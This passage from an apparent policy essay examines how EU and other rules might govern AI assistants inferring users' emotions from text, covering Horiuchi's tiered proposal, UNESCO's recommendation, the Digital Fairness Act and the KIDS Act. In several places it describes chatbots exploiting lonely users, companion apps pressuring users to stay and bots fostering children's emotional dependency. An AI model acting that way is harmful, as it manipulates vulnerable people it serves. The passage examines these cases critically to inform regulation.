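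The definitions leave some gaps, however. A momentary reaction is not a core attribute, so this prohibition might not cover an assistant that detected her loneliness at two in the morning but didn't retain the inference. It also might not cover a model that learned from user feedback to exploit lonely users, because the definition of personalised manipulation requires design. Question 2 doesn't require design, but it covers only consequential choices, and buying a small subscription may not count as one.

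Protective uses would face different duties depending on what the operator does. Alerting a friend tells a third party about the user's mental health, so it needs at least the explicit permission required in tier 2. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature suits this requirement because users sign up for it in advance. Checking everyone's messages for suicidal intent is harder to accommodate, because it would probably count as continuous monitoring and many users have never agreed to it. Horiuchi would allow an exception only with a specific legal basis and evidence that a less intrusive method would not work. An automatic call to the police would be in tier 3 or prohibited, since a mistaken visit can do serious harm.

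### The UNESCO Recommendation

The proposal draws on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted on 11 November 2025. Neurotechnology means devices that record or influence the nervous system, but Horiuchi explains that paragraph 17 calls for the same ethical principles to apply to neural, indirect neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. Such data can include typed messages.

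Paragraph 83 recommends flexible rules with tiers based on risk. Paragraphs 85 and 86 recommend that countries consider treating all data that allow such inferences as sensitive. They also address companies that make a service conditional on such data, share the data without a legal basis or explicit opt-in, or use them for targeted advertising without free and informed consent.

The Recommendation is not binding, and the three conditions, the seven questions and the number of tiers are Horiuchi's additions. Taken literally, the Recommendation's approach to sensitive data is very broad, because almost any long conversation reveals something about a person's state of mind. A country that followed it strictly might have to treat a chat about pasta as sensitive. Regulating the attribution instead avoids this, because the rules would apply only once someone used the chat to draw conclusions about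 the user's mind.

### Reasons to keep the biometric line

One reason to treat biometric data differently is that people generally control their words better than their faces and voices. The preschool children who received a disappointing gift were an exception, because they managed to smile while their remarks revealed what they felt. Hiding a brain signal is much harder than controlling words, faces or voices.

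The line is also fairly easy to apply. An inspector can check whether a program receives sound or video. To apply Horiuchi's second condition, she would have to find out what a score means to the people who use it, which might require reading internal documents and interviewing managers. The line is less clear for typing rhythm and voice modes in which one model processes both the words and the sound.

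The best argument for treating text differently is that understanding language includes understanding feelings. Ifländer and colleagues point out that older conversational systems inferred the user's emotion and produced the reply in separate steps. Legislators could have banned the first step and allowed the second. In a language model, the user's emotional state shapes the reply directly. A developer can remove emotion detection from video-call software without ruining the calls, but can't easily do the same with a language model. This argument supports letting assistants understand feelings in text, but it doesn't justify an employer keeping a list of who sounded angry.

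A broad rule could also block protective uses. Under the Illinois act, a psychologist cannot let software check a client's messages for suicidal intent. Legislators can write exceptions, but they have to foresee which ones people will need.

### Reasons to abandon it

The main argument against distinguishing inferences by source is that the same decision can follow from either source. An applicant whom an employer rejects as unstable is no better off if the evidence came from her blog. Horiuchi accepts that the source can matter, because a brain implant is more invasive than a text box and harder to stop using. The proposal therefore adds duties for invasive devices but still covers text boxes.

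People may also not expect anyone to score their words. Someone who writes an angry complaint expects the reader to notice the anger, but probably does not expect a program to rate every complaint and save the results. Users of chat assistants know that a machine reads their messages, and many want it to understand their tone, but they can want a sympathetic answer without agreeing to a permanent record of their emotions.

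Companies can also switch inputs, for instance by transcribing their employees' calls and analysing only the words. In the experiment with the humanoid robot, the transcript indicated people's feelings more accurately, so switching might improve an employer's results. There is no public evidence that companies have switched to avoid the ban, perhaps because weak enforcement has given them little reason to.

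Adding text to the list of regulated inputs would still leave gaps. Horiuchi cites a study in which data that smartphones collected in the background helped predict how severe people's depression would be. Some of those data might count as behavioural biometrics, but others might be neither biometric data nor text.

The arguments for the line are therefore convincing as reasons not to ban implicit inference, but weak as reasons to exempt scores and labels.

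### Extending the ban, regulating uses or offering a switch

The EU could extend its ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools to cover inferring emotions from any data and then recording them or passing them on, with an exception for emergencies. This would protect office clerks from mood scores nearly as well as the Platform Work Directive protects couriers. It would not protect people outside those settings, such as a bank's customers or a lonely person at home.

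Another option is to regulate only harmful uses, such as manipulation and gatekeeping (using the inference to decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school). Horiuchi considers this the most serious alternative and prefers it wherever the law can define the harmful act directly. This approach leaves protective uses legal and can cover an assistant that exploits a feeling without storing anything. It can also cover companion apps that beg every user to stay, which no rule about inference would cover.

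This option's weakness is that it applies late. A company could keep a record of a person's low moods for years and sell it several times before anyone made a decision that the person could challenge. By then, they might be unable to find out where the record came from. Horiuchi therefore also wants duties on access, correction, storage and transfer. The GDPR already imposes many of these duties in the EU, so a law limited to uses would leave a smaller gap there than in a country without a similar privacy law.

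The mildest option is to require companies to disclose emotion inference and let people switch it off. An operator could easily offer a setting that keeps feelings out of memory notes and advertising, but it couldn't honestly claim that the setting stops the model from understanding feelings, so the law would have to specify what the switch controls. A switch would also be of little use to an employee whose manager can see that she has used it.

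Disclosure has limits even when people are free to choose. Ifländer and colleagues argue that a rational warning can hardly correct an emotional state, and cite research in which some users still believed a chatbot was human after being told it wasn't. Keeping emotion tracking off until the user turns it on would probably help more, since people often leave settings as they are.

### The Digital Fairness Act

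On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It is meant to tackle manipulative design, addictive products and online profiling, especially profiling that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Because it is a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state, but only 12 months after entering into force. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on it.

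The proposal restricts emotional targeting less than the Commission had suggested it might. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the earlier consultation mentioned advertising that exploits "negative mental states". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 12 would instead ban advertising based on profiling when the company knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses the GDPR's categories of sensitive data. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include it.

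Article 12 would still improve on current law by extending rules that now cover only online platforms to other companies, presumably including those that run chat assistants. But it has the same gap as the current rules, because companies could still base advertisements on inferred loneliness unless this broke one of the proposal's more general rules.

Article 10 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The proposal also redefines who counts as vulnerable. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the new test borrows the wording about serious misfortunes and circumstances from the current rules on aggressive practices. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. *The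 EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that distress, exhaustion or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure.

Article 13 would ban harmful personalised prices for people the company knows are minors or vulnerable. Neither Article 12 nor Article 13 would require companies to collect more data to find out who these people are. This sensibly avoids making a shop analyse every customer's mood, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid learning which customers are minors or vulnerable.

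For chatbots, the most relevant provision is probably Article 17, on addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that it counts "certain AI interactions" among these features and mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. Turning off an addictive feature would not necessarily stop the chatbot from inferring feelings. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people blamed the law. The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in.

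The proposal could still help users of companion apps. Sibony and colleagues note that the proposal expressly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, which consumer law protects from unfair influence. An app that pressures a user not to say goodbye could therefore break the law even if she buys nothing. The Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some large cross-border infringements.

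Before the proposal came out, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank, argued that the EU already has a mature framework for vulnerable people and sensitive data, and that another law would add to the fragmentation. This objection is reasonable for children and health data. It is weaker for loneliness, which the existing categories mostly don't cover, although the proposed Article 12 doesn't cover it either.

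### The proposed KIDS Act

A second proposal, the KIDS Act, deals with chatbots more directly. Writing for the European Parliament's research service, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reported in May that the EU still had no specific legal framework for AI companions. The Commission proposed the Act on 17 September. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

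According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Article 14 would cover both companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. They could not simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, or any analysis derived from it, unless safety requires it.

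This limit on memory applies whatever the source of the inference, because a conclusion that a child is lonely is an analysis of her conversations whether it came from her words or her voice. The safety exception also avoids the main problem with New York's twelve-hour limit, because an assistant could still consider that a child had mentioned suicide the day before.

The ban on creating dependency will be harder to apply. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and encourages her to come back whenever she feels misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, but over several months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of other people. A provider would have to predict this before launch, although the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The safety exception could also tempt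 operators to keep nearly everything a child confides, in case it later matters for her safety.
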